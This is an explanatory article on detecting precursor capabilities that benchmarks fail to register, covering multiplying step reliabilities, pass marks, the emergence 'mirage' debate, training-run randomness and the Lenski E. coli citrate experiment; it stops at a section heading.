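# Detecting precursor capabilities that benchmarks fail to measure

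## What is a precursor capability?

A precursor capability, or precursor, is an ability or internal change that appears in an AI system before a more advanced ability and makes that ability possible or much easier to acquire. The more advanced ability, which evaluators ultimately want to know about, is called the target ability. Evaluators care about precursors because a system that has almost everything the target ability requires can still score zero on a test of that ability, the same score as a system that has none of it.

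Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model does nine of them well but always fails the tenth. Its end-to-end score, the share of attempts in which it completes the whole task, is 0%. Its predecessor managed two steps and also scored 0%. A graded score gives credit for partial success, so it would credit the newer model with nine steps and its predecessor with two. Once a later model learns the missing step, the end-to-end score can jump from zero to a high value in a single release. The size of the jump depends on the reliabilities of all ten steps multiplied together. Researchers call such apparently sudden gains emergence.

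Something similar happened with a hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. With the same computing budget per attempt, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. No model finished, so the end-to-end score stayed at zero for all eighteen months. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's new model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. Opus 4.6, on a larger budget than before, averaged 16. Readers could tell from the step counts that models were getting closer to finishing, but not when one would finish, because the remaining steps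 could have been easy or very hard.

### Ability, performance and benchmark

Researchers use "ability" and "capability" interchangeably. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition of the concept. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a definition that suits testing, in which a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Reliably" excludes lucky successes, such as a correct proof that a program printing random words would eventually produce.

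Performance is what a model does under particular conditions. A model can perform badly at a task it is able to do, or perform well without having the ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but gets them wrong in a badly lit room. They also describe instructing a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asking it for 23 + 34, which it gets right without doing the addition. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* cites a 2024 experiment by Hu and Frank that found hidden competence in several fairly small language models. The probabilities these models gave to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did badly on a task that required them to make that judgement.

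A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It tests one version of an ability and, in practice, under one set of conditions, so Harding and Sharadin treat a benchmark result as evidence about an ability rather than a definition of it. According to Anwar and colleagues, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it misunderstood what the tester wanted, or that safety training suppresses an ability it still has.

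### How training works

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the predictions. The loss is the model's prediction error. For a single token it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Developers average this over many tokens, and compute a separate validation loss on text they kept out of training.

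A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. By testing a series of checkpoints, a researcher can find out roughly when an ability appeared.

Developers usually begin by pretraining a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform at its best, using prompts, tools or training.

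### Three kinds of precursor

A **component** is a working part of the target ability, like each of the nine steps in the ten-step task. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) cites a chess example from a public collection of test tasks, in which only large models could find the checkmate move, but smaller models had already been improving steadily at proposing legal moves. Testing for a component means measuring it by itself, which leaves out the work of joining the parts together. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which each test specific skills in isolation, but it completed the 32-step attack in only three out of ten attempts.

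An **enabling change** raises the chance of acquiring the target ability later without performing any part of it. Biologists who study evolving bacteria call this potentiation. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, deliberately produced one in a language model with 0.6 billion weights. Two identical copies of the model played a game in which they gave two answers, each either A or B. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Schulz then trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer symbols. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers improved faster in all eight pairs of copies, by about 4 percentage points of expected reward on average. On two of the four answer sequences that Schulz taught, this copy started behind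 the other but overtook it.

Testing the two copies' answers before the new training would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order on those sequences. The direct way to find an enabling change is to train the model further on the target task and measure how fast it learns. Schulz was also able to forecast, before the new training began, which copy would learn faster and by how much, by simulating the training on a simplified linear model built from each copy's weights. The effect is modest and the game is tiny, but the twin design makes other explanations unlikely. A follow-up in which both copies trained on identical answers gave the same result.

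An **unexpressed ability** is one that the system already has but does not show under the test's conditions. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and asked it for a small blue circle, which it had never seen. For part of training, the ordinary request failed, but they could get a small blue circle by directly altering the network's internal state. The model therefore had the ability before the ordinary request could elicit it. The right test for an unexpressed ability is elicitation, which means keeping the same model and changing the conditions.

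The same idea has some support in language models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models with versions trained to reason at length. They steered the base model's internal activity toward reasoning habits, such as checking a result, and used the trained version to determine when to do so. This closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores for versions trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% for versions trained to imitate another model's worked solutions. The larger figure suggests that much of what reinforcement learning seemed to teach was already in the base model. It doesn't show that the whole ability was there, because the timing still came from the trained version.

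The border between an unexpressed ability and a new one is blurred for a more general reason. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model which can add will also multiply if the prompt explains, with demonstrations, how to multiply by repeated addition. It is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or creates one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces this yes-or-no question with a measure of how close a model is to an ability, namely the size of the program that someone has to add to the model to reach a given level of performance. For one small pretrained model on school mathematics problems, performance levelled off only when the added program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, raised the scores and drastically reduced the size of the program needed.

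### Precursor, correlate, or one route among several

Many things change together during training, so a change that regularly comes before the target ability may be only a correlate, which shares a cause with the ability but does not contribute to it. A change that does contribute may still be only one of several routes to the ability. Observing checkpoints cannot distinguish these cases. A more direct test is to retrain the model without the supposed precursor and see whether the target ability still develops.

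Chen and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Partway through training, some of its attention heads (units that determine which other words the model draws on) abruptly specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a noun and its adjective. Soon afterwards, the model's score on a grammar test jumps. When the researchers penalised this kind of attention throughout training, the score never jumped. This is good evidence that the internal structure is necessary, at least for this network and this way of training it. However, across ordinary runs that differed only in their random starting point, the strength of the structure did not correlate with the model's abilities, so relying on correlation would have led the team to dismiss a real precursor.

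*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for a better-known candidate, induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They form suddenly, along with a sharp drop in loss, and earlier researchers took that moment as the beginning of in-context learning in general, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-weight model with a loss that excluded every token such copying could predict, 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Yet the ability to continue a list such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with a word that is not in the prompt appeared at about the same point in training. By the end of training, the altered model scored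 22.1% on such tasks when the examples could not give the answer away, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

A control run indicated that the altered model's weaker copying was not simply due to learning from fewer tokens. When the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, copying was almost unaffected. The method suppressed copying without eliminating it, though, and the little that remained may have been enough. Still, the result does not fit the strong form of the earlier claim, that the sudden formation of these heads has to come first.

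Removing a candidate precursor cannot show whether it is only a correlate or a dispensable route to the target ability, because the ability still develops in both cases. Researchers also have to add the candidate early and see whether it helps. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports such an experiment. A small amount of fine-tuning gave models habits such as checking their work and backtracking, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains even in models that had lacked those habits before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples came from a single number game, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

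| Claim about the candidate | Remove it during training | Add it early |
|---|---|---|
| It is a mere correlate | The target ability arrives on schedule | Nothing changes |
| It is one of several routes | The target ability still arrives, perhaps later | The target ability arrives sooner or more easily |
| It is necessary | The target ability does not arrive | The target ability may arrive sooner, if nothing else is missing |

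Disabling part of a finished model shows whether the model uses that part, but Chen and colleagues stress that this does not show whether the model needed it while learning. An early change could enable a later capability and then fall out of use, so a test on the finished model would miss it.

People who use the word "precursor" do not always mean that the capability is necessary. In safety policy, however, Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines precursors as "but for" skills, without which some dangerous action would be impossible. Only a removal experiment can properly support the claim that a skill meets this definition. Even a necessary precursor does not guarantee the later ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) advises anyone using a precursor as an alarm to create training runs in which the precursor forms but the ability stays blocked, so that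 any warning is a false alarm.

### The metric as instrument and as goal

People can use a metric as an instrument, to track progress, or as a goal, to decide which version of a system to keep or what to train it to do. These uses are easy to confuse, and a metric that works well for one can work badly for the other.

Validation loss is the standard example of both uses at once. Developers watch it to track pretraining, and they also choose the training settings that give the lowest value. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested the second use in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. For a model of one billion weights that had trained for a long time relative to its size, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, but the model trained with 0.3 did best after fine-tuning on reasoning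 tasks. A developer who chose by validation loss would have discarded the better starting point, and with it an enabling change that the loss does not measure, even though the loss figures were accurate.

A measure can also stop working when training changes. Researchers had tracked in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, because a model that learns from context should predict better as the context grows. In ordinary training, this difference rises sharply when the model learns to copy. Şahin and colleagues trained models without rewarding copying, and the measure got worse even though in-context learning still developed.

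Using a metric to guide training also changes the training, so it can make the metric unreliable in the same way. In the ten-step task, the number of steps completed is a useful measure of a model's progress. But if developers reward that number, they may get a model that completes nine easy steps flawlessly and has made no progress on the tenth. The end-to-end score is a better target because it measures exactly what developers want, but it doesn't show how close the model is while it remains at zero.

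## Why can a test score stay at zero while a model improves?

The model produces an output, a rule converts it into a mark, and the tester averages the marks over many attempts and questions to get a test score. Any of these stages can hide progress. Success may require many steps to all go right, the rule may give no credit below a pass mark, the tester may make too few attempts to catch a rare success, or losses on some questions may cancel gains on others. These effects follow from arithmetic, but researchers have disputed since 2023 whether they explain the sudden jumps reported in large language models.

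### Steps that multiply

Suppose a task has *k* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The model then completes the whole task with probability *p^k*. For a task of ten steps:

| Success rate per step | Steps right on average | Whole task | Chance of no success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
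| 70% | 7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | practically zero |

Per-step reliability rises by 20 points from each row to the next. The first increase adds less than 3 points to the end-to-end score, and the second adds 32. The weakest of these models gets half the steps right, but a tester who gives it 100 attempts will most likely record zero successes. The chance of finishing falls further as tasks get longer. On the 32-step network attack described earlier, a model with 90% reliability per step would have a 3% chance of finishing, and one with 98% would have a 52% chance.

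Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that a model with per-step reliability *p* can complete a task of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with success rate *s*. At a success rate of one half, a model can complete about 7 steps if it is 90% reliable per step, 69 if it is 99% reliable, and 693 if it is 99.9% reliable. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would raise its score on a test of single steps by less than one point.

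Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time on the easy half of a set of ten-step tasks, and 10% of the time on the hard half. The average per step is 50%, as in the first row of the table, but the model completes about 17% of the tasks. Errors that cluster like this make the end-to-end score rise earlier than *p^k* predicts. They also make repeated attempts at a single task less informative, because a model that fails a hard task once will probably fail it a hundred times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) cites evidence of such clustering in data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

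Recovery from errors can matter even more. If a model with a 70% success rate per step notices every failure and gets one fresh try, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 2.8% to 39%, even though its first tries are no better. The ability to notice and repair mistakes is therefore a separate component that a test of single first tries doesn't measure. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared 63 failed runs by an older and a newer model and found that agents had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

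Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history. Models made more new errors when the history contained more past ones. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Under a strict end-to-end rule, the attempt already fails at the first mistake, so this effect mainly lowers graded scores and the chance of recovery.

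The formula also assumes that a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Ruiqi Zhao compared accuracy on the same first steps when the model was asked for only those steps and when it was asked for twice as many. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, seemingly largely because the model had longer lists to consult. A value of *p* measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones.

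Researchers also can't simply infer *p* from how success declines with task length. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, but METR found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, but Ruiqi Zhao proves that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, could produce the same curve.

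### Pass marks

A pass mark can hide progress even in a task with a single step. Let *q* be a hidden score that rises smoothly as a model improves, and let the test score be 1 if *q* is at least some threshold *τ* and 0 otherwise. The test score stays at 0 until *q* reaches *τ*, then jumps to 1 and stays there. Over many questions, the average score is the share of questions on which *q* ≥ *τ*. This average also jumps if the questions are about equally hard, because *q* reaches *τ* on most of them at about the same time, but it climbs gradually if they vary widely in difficulty.

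Multiple-choice tests usually give a mark only when the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Suppose a model assigns 10% to the right option and 60% to a wrong one. If a later model assigns them 40% and 45%, the gap has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 5, but the model still scores zero on the question.

Exact-match scoring accepts an answer only if it matches the reference completely. If a model's digit errors are independent, its chance of passing is therefore the product of its chances of getting each digit right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time scores 3% on exact match and has 2.5 wrong digits on average. At 90% per digit, it scores 59% and has half a wrong digit on average. The strict rule is reasonable, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, but it doesn't measure how wrong an answer is.

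### Too few attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A tester who has seen only failures can rule out success rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 100 failures, that limit is about 3%, so the tester cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table above from each other or from a model with no ability. If the success rate is 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

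In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure called PassUntil to measure very low success rates. It samples answers to a question until *r* of them have passed, where *r* is 1 or 2, or until it reaches 100,000 samples. If *r* answers pass within *K* samples, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. In small models that an ordinary test would score at zero, they found success rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size.

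They then used these tiny rates to make forecasts. The loss on each token of a correct answer tends to fall as a power of model size *N*. If success depends on getting the answer's tokens right, the success rate should follow exp(−*cN*^(−*α*)), where *c* and *α* are constants fitted to the smaller models. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion weights and used the smaller models in each series to predict the largest one's scores. They fitted each question separately, and used the loss on the reference answer to help with questions too hard for the small models to pass. Their best forecast was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the largest model in one series and it scored 5.990%. In the other series, the forecast was about 3% too high on HumanEval and 19% too high on a task of guessing films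 from emoji.

PassUntil needs tasks whose answers can be checked automatically and on which guessing almost never works. A guesser passes a four-option question a quarter of the time, and this noise hides any small gain. Sampling an hours-long agent task thousands of times would be very expensive, and some questions yielded no success even in 100,000 samples.

The forecasting rule also did not hold everywhere. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must pick up a deliberately odd pattern from examples. On five, performance improved faster than the rule allows as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models gave no usable estimate. They proved that a chain of steps cannot cause this acceleration if each step follows the rule, because the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest instead that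 models contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one takes over, but so far the only evidence for this explanation is that it fits the curves.

### Averages that cancel

If a fraction *w* of the questions are easy, the overall score is *wE* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *E* and *H* are the scores on the easy and hard questions. The overall score stays flat whenever a gain in one term equals the loss in the other. For example, if half the questions are easy, a model could go from 40% to 50% on them and from 30% to 20% on the hard ones, and its overall score would stay at 35%.

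An average score can stay flat while a model gets better at some questions and worse at others. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) reports this effect on some tasks known for sudden jumps in score. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. These trends offset each other at first, and the average rose sharply when scores on easy questions began their final rise. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to forecast where the jump would come.

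A milder form of this problem can occur even when the model gets no worse on any question. Hu and colleagues note that an average can hide progress on hard questions under much larger changes on easy ones. If the success rate on the hard half of a test rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, it has improved a hundredfold, but the average rises by only about 0.05 points. Grouping the questions by difficulty before averaging fixes both problems.

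### The "mirage" argument

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the models were improving smoothly, and that the apparent jumps in ability came mainly from the researchers' choice of metric and partly from too little test data.

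Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens someone would have to change to reach the right answer, the jump became a steady improvement. They then returned to exact match and generated more test questions. Every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length about as fast as *p^k* predicts.

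Schaeffer and colleagues also found that exact match and the multiple-choice rule accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had labelled in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two metrics. A more direct test used LaMDA, a Google language model whose outputs were public. They rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the truth. The jumps disappeared. They also created new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing metrics sharp enough to produce them.

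The arithmetic result is convincing because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. It shows that a score can jump without a sudden improvement in the model, though not that every jump happens this way.

### Skills that combine in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, while *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) followed a single model through training. The model generated images of simple shapes that could be circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. It was trained on only some of the eight combinations. The small blue triangle was left out, and it differed in at least two properties from every combination in the training data. For each generated image, classifiers separately estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the researchers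 multiplied the three.

The model produced rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but it was still strongly biased towards red at the tenth. At around the fortieth, it suddenly began producing small blue triangles. Meanwhile, an additive score, which gives credit for each property separately, rose smoothly. Okawa and colleagues call this smooth rise deceptive because the model could not yet do the task they set. The separate scores are more useful than either total because they show that colour was the missing component.

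A simple model shows why combinations of skills arrive late and fast. Suppose a network needs *n* basic skills and has probability *p* of acquiring each one in any time step, independently and permanently. After *t* steps, it has all of them with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1 and ten skills, this is about 1% after 10 steps, 27% after 20 and 65% after 30. The network already has six or seven of the ten skills on average after 10 steps.

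Okawa and colleagues found a similar order of learning, with some exceptions, on photographs of faces, but they warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models. A sudden jump may also come partly from a model becoming able to use an ability it already had but didn't express, as with the small blue circles in Park and colleagues' study.

### Could anyone have chosen the smooth measure in advance?

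In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported other scientists' objection that the mirage paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One difficulty is that Schaeffer and colleagues knew which ability to look for, because the jump had already happened. Finding a smooth measure afterwards does not show that an evaluator would have picked it beforehand from among all the other quantities that were also changing smoothly.

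Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case because each sum has one right answer and *p^k* converts accuracy per digit into accuracy on the whole sum. Hu and colleagues point out that this conversion generally fails elsewhere. For instance, many different programs can solve the same programming problem, so the probability a model assigns to one reference solution does not determine how often it will succeed. They add that a smooth curve on a substitute metric does not explain the jump on the metric people care about.

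*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a follow-up by Schaeffer and others, starts from the observation that researchers can predict a large model's overall loss well, but its specific abilities much less well. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) connects this difficulty to the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives those options as well as the right one, and these probabilities need not follow a simple trend.

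Some smooth measures improve without any progress on the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option test in which each letter is correct equally often. A model that always answers A with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. One that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that some of the smooth improvement in the mirage paper was of this kind. By their reckoning, only the largest LaMDA model beat blind guessing on the four tasks shown there. They also object to tracking only the probability of the right answer, because the wrong answers can become more probable at the same time.

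### Abilities that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du and colleagues also offer evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted scores against training loss, the results for all three sizes fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

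They adjust the score so that chance is zero. Under their rule, performance is 0 while the loss *L* is above a threshold *η*, and *f*(*L*) once it is below, where *f* rises as the loss falls. Because loss declines predictably with model size, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. To check whether the scoring method had created the threshold, they rescored the two exams using the probability given to the right option, and then using the Brier score with 0.75 as its baseline. Neither measure showed real improvement until the loss fell below the threshold.

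This is good evidence for the exams. The mathematics results are less secure because Du and colleagues report only exact match for them, which would hide early progress on multi-step problems, where the chances of getting each step right multiply. Some researchers explain the exam result differently. They think MMLU scores jump when a model learns to handle the multiple-choice format, which would mean the model already had the knowledge but didn't show it. However, scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning, which is evidence against this explanation.

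The loss threshold of 2.2 was also identified in hindsight, after the models had crossed it, and it depends on the training text and how the developers split it into tokens. An evaluator waiting for a new ability would have the loss curve but would not know where on it the threshold lies.

### Chance differences between training runs

Researchers usually plot one training run for each model size. But runs with identical settings still differ by random seed, which sets chance details such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful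 runs rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher who followed one seed at each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on the seeds.

The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. They found the same split in a language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies of the model, randomly reset part of the final layers in each, and trained the copies on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they could not follow the format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, both in their scores and in their loss on the questions. Above 20%, all the copies scored roughly at chance or better.

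These results complicate both sides of the dispute. The gap between success and failure remained under a continuous metric, contrary to what the mirage account would suggest. But some smaller models had already learned the skill, so the size at which one run jumped was not a fixed threshold. The quantity that changes smoothly is the probability that a run succeeds. Estimating it takes many runs, and a developer training one very large model has only one. The evidence comes from small models and partly reset ones, so the size of this effect in the largest models remains uncertain.

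*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct case of a graded score giving no warning. The experiment used Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. The probability it gave to the right digit stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

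Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to new patterns in the model's attention heads. When they copied these patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. Their checkpoints were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so they would have missed a short, gradual rise between two of them. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand could also have been missed, since both probabilities count as "very small". Even so, a tester tracking the probability in the ordinary way would have had no useful warning of the jump.

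*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. Much of the disagreement comes from people considering different cases. The mirage account works well when an answer has many parts that a model gets right more and more often, but poorly when a model either learns a mechanism during a training run or doesn't.

### Which precursors does a graded score reveal?

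A graded score reveals component skills when the tester can identify and score each part of the task, such as the digits of a sum or the colour of a shape. It works best if the tester reports the parts separately. In a task where each step depends on the last, counting completed steps reveals only the skills needed before the first step the model fails. A model that would do well on steps seven to ten gets no credit for them while it is stuck on step six, unless the tester also starts some attempts from step seven.

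With enough samples, a graded score can also reveal an ability that works only rarely. It can reveal some unexpressed abilities, such as the grammatical knowledge that Hu and Frank found in models' probabilities, but not an ability that the test's prompt fails to elicit. In Park and colleagues' experiment, for example, grading the images more finely would not have revealed the ability they found by altering the network's internal state.

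A graded score can't detect enabling changes, because they perform no part of the target ability and so add nothing to the model's answers that could earn credit. It also gives little or no warning of a component that forms abruptly, because the score and the ability rise together. Detecting such a component earlier requires a measure of progress taken from inside the network, if one exists.

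## Can a change that no test detects make a later ability possible?

The best-studied case of an enabling change comes from bacteria. For about 31,000 generations, one laboratory population could not feed on citrate, a compound in its food supply, and then it gained the ability. Biologists had frozen samples of its ancestors along the way, so they could later find out which ones had been close to gaining it. They found good evidence that a hidden change came first, although later work suggests it was less essential than it seemed.

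### Twelve flasks

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the set-up. Each population lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of the population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later.

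The medium also contains about twelve times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this to a 1950 recipe, which included extra citrate because it made penicillin kill more bacteria in a procedure for isolating mutants. Later laboratories kept the recipe for other purposes.

*E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. But it does process citrate inside the cell as part of its ordinary metabolism, and it has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate in from outside. It switches this gene on only when there is no oxygen. The founding strain therefore had the main components of the ability, but one of them was inactive under the conditions in the flask.

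For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations began to use the citrate, although each went through billions of mutations, enough for every single-letter change to the genome to have occurred many times. In January 2003, one flask turned unusually cloudy, a sign that it held far more cells than the glucose could support. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. It turned cloudy again within three weeks, and this time tests showed that the bacteria were *E. coli* carrying that population's own mutations.

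With a more sensitive test on the frozen samples, the researchers found bacteria that used citrate weakly at generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5% of the population. The daily check for cloudiness had missed the ability for some 1,500 generations because the early citrate users were too few, and used citrate too poorly, to make the flask cloudy.

### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

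The long wait had two main possible explanations. The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or a mutation that could occur, or have its effect, only after certain earlier ones. To distinguish these explanations, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) revived ancestors from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If earlier mutations mattered, later ancestors should be more likely to evolve the ability, whereas all ancestors should have the same chance if only a rare mutation was missing.

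The researchers ran three versions of the replay. In the first, they repeated the daily transfers for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited weeks for colonies to appear.

| Replay | Attempts | Attempts that produced citrate users | Starting generations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers in flasks | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
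| Plates watched for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| Plates with more cells, watched for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

Across the three replays, none of the 852 attempts that started from generation 15,000 or earlier succeeded, while 17 of the 2,360 that started from generation 20,000 or later did. The largest replay's result was not statistically significant by itself (*p* = 0.08), but a pattern this strong across all three would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

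The later bacteria were not simply mutating faster. An unrelated mutation occurred at nearly the same rate, within 1%, in the founding strain and in seven clones (groups of identical cells, each grown from one cell) that had succeeded in a replay. In those seven clones, mutations to citrate use occurred at an estimated 0.66 per trillion cells per generation. The founding strain produced no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells, so by the 3/*n* rule from the previous section its rate was probably below 0.36 per trillion. The enabling change therefore appears to have at least roughly doubled the rate, and it may have raised it much more. The estimate for the later clones rests on only two successes, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

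A growth test on citrate could not have revealed any of this, because a clone from generation 5,000 and a clone from generation 30,000 would both have shown no growth. A replay lets each clone's descendants evolve and compares how often they acquire the ability. The nearest counterpart in machine learning is fine-tuning saved checkpoints on the target task.

The replays could show that later clones were closer to the ability as a group, but not reliably which individual clones were. Even among the later starting points, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The first two replays used the same clones, but none of the clones that succeeded in one succeeded in the other. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a particular clone was far from the ability.

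### Potentiation, actualization and refinement

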